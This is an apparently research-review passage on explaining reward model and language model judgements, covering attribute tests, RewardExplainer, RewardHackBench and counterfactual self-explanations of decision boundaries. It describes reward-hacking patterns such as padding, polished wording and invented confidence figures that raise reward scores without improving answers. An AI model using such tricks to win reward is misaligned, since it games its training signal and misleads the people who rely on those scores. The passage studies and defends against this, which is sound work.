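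Calderon and colleagues also used the attributes to help judges in the 10% to 30% of cases where swapping the order of the two answers changed the judge's choice. In these cases, they asked the judge which answer better fitted four attributes that people weight more heavily than the judge does. Agreement with people rose by 4 to 11 points, compared with 2 to 5 points for random attributes. They nevertheless state that their method isn't causal.

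Some checks test only whether a proposed reason sounds right. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), which sorts preferences into 21 categories, participants read two answers, learned that most people preferred the first, and selected the reasons they thought explained this preference. Their selections show which reasons people find plausible, but the people who originally chose between the answers may have had other reasons.

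### Testing each proposal by adding and removing it

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests every proposed attribute in both directions. GPT-5-mini adds the attribute to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. Neither edit has to flip the preference.

They also use such tests to train a small language model to propose better attributes. For each pair of answers, the training data contains attributes that passed both tests and an equal number that didn't, and the model learns to favour the first kind. The table shows how often attributes from three sources passed both tests on 300 new pairs, with three attributes per pair. The trained model here is Qwen3-4B:

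| Source of the attributes | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by GPT-4o from a fixed list | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| Proposed freely by GPT-4o | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| Proposed by the trained model | 48.4% | 41.4% | 42.9% |

The fixed list comes from Jiang and colleagues. Attributes written for each pair did better than this list, and training improved the results further, but more than half of the trained model's proposals still failed at least one test.

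The tests are also easy to pass if, as it appears, any change in the right direction counts. A rewrite that shifts the score up or down at random would pass both tests 25% of the time. The fixed list did slightly worse, possibly because attributes that don't distinguish the two answers count as failures. He and colleagues don't report a comparison with unrelated edits, which would show how often such edits actually pass both tests.

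Six patterns identified from 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral may earn points without improving an answer. They include padding, polished language, repeating the user's details and more decisive wording. In one demonstration, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". "Polished language" is easier to act on than "clarity" because an editor knows what to change.

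The team then added such patterns to answers that people had rejected and retrained the reward models to keep ranking those answers lower. On RewardHackBench, which tests whether reward models resist superficial tricks, FsfairX improved from 70.2% to 77.8% and RM-Mistral from 70.2% to 78.7%, but Skywork gained only about 1 point. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data produced 60% to 71% of these gains, so the named attributes account for less than half of the improvement.

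One of the six patterns, "credibility through quantified uncertainty", is doubtful. The paper illustrates it by adding "roughly 80–90% confidence" to the answer about accuracy. Nothing in the user's question supports that figure, so the edit changes the answer's claims as well as its style. A reward model that learned to penalise uncertainty ranges in general might also mark down an answer that correctly mentioned the variation of about 2 percentage points given in the question.

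### Asking the model what would change its answer

A language model can also explain its own predictions. Suppose it predicts that a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease, and a doctor asks what would have changed the prediction. The model might reply that it would have predicted low risk at a pressure of 110. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested such replies from seven language models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

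They used three small prediction tasks, about income, house prices and heart disease, with two to four attributes each. Every task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so they could run the model on all of them and look up the smallest change that would flip its prediction. This is rarely possible with ordinary text, which has too many possible edits to try.

When the researchers simply asked a model for a counterfactual, the answer usually flipped the prediction but changed far more than necessary. O3's answers always flipped it, but they exceeded the smallest sufficient change by 16% to 50% of the largest possible distance, depending on the task. When asked how a house could be worth more than $1.5 million, O3 set every attribute to its maximum in 46% of cases (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors). An attribute list based on this reply would include all four,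 even if more floor space alone would have been enough.

When they asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little:

| | Any counterfactual | Smallest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction flips, income task | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Exactly the smallest change that works, all tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |

These are averages over the seven models. For the heart patient, such a reply might give a pressure of 133 when the model would still predict high risk at that pressure. A doctor who believed the reply would think the prediction was much closer to changing than it was.

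Mayne and colleagues found that unstable predictions explain little of the failure, since 91.4% of one model's failed income counterfactuals also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic wasn't the whole problem either, because o3 always identified the nearest of four options in a separate test. In the 30 chains of reasoning they read, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if some other model were making the prediction. Telling the model to predict its own behaviour step by step raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

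These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, although the more capable of the seven had no clear advantage. A simple remedy for counterfactuals that don't work is to run the model on each one and try again if the prediction hasn't changed, as iFlip does.

Kalyvas and colleagues, who found that flip rates rose steeply with model size, are more optimistic. The edits to film reviews and sentence pairs generally stayed close to the originals, and larger models made a greater share of their edits to words people had marked as evidence (a correlation of 0.78). However, the two studies measure different things, since an edit that changes five words of a long review is close to the original even if changing one word would have been enough. The model sizes also differ. Kalyvas and colleagues included some models with about a billion parameters, while the smallest that Mayne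 and colleagues tested had 27 billion. Size may matter much more among small models than among large ones.

### Attributes that the model leaves out

Neither study measures how often a model fails to mention an attribute that influenced its answer. The score that Kalyvas and colleagues use depends only on where a model's edits fall, not on how much of the marked evidence they cover, because a small edit shouldn't cover all of it. A model that changes one important word and ignores three others can therefore get a perfect score.

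Asking for the smallest change can make omissions more likely. Mayne and colleagues measure changes by Gower's distance, which in its usual form divides each attribute's difference by its full range and averages the results. With four attributes, changing a patient's sex from male to female adds 0.25, the most any single attribute can add. If blood pressure ranges over 100 points, lowering it by 25 adds only about 0.06. When either change would flip the prediction, the smallest counterfactual changes only blood pressure, so the doctor doesn't learn that changing the patient's sex would also have flipped it.

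The heart disease data would allow a direct test, because it contains the model's prediction for every combination of attributes. For each patient, researchers could check whether changing sex alone flips the prediction, then count how often the model's explanation mentions sex. In ordinary text, they would have to edit the unmentioned attributes one at a time and compare the results with those of matched edits. They could sensibly start with demographic attributes, since race was among the three attributes that most influenced GPT-4o's judgements of job applicants in *LIBERTy*.
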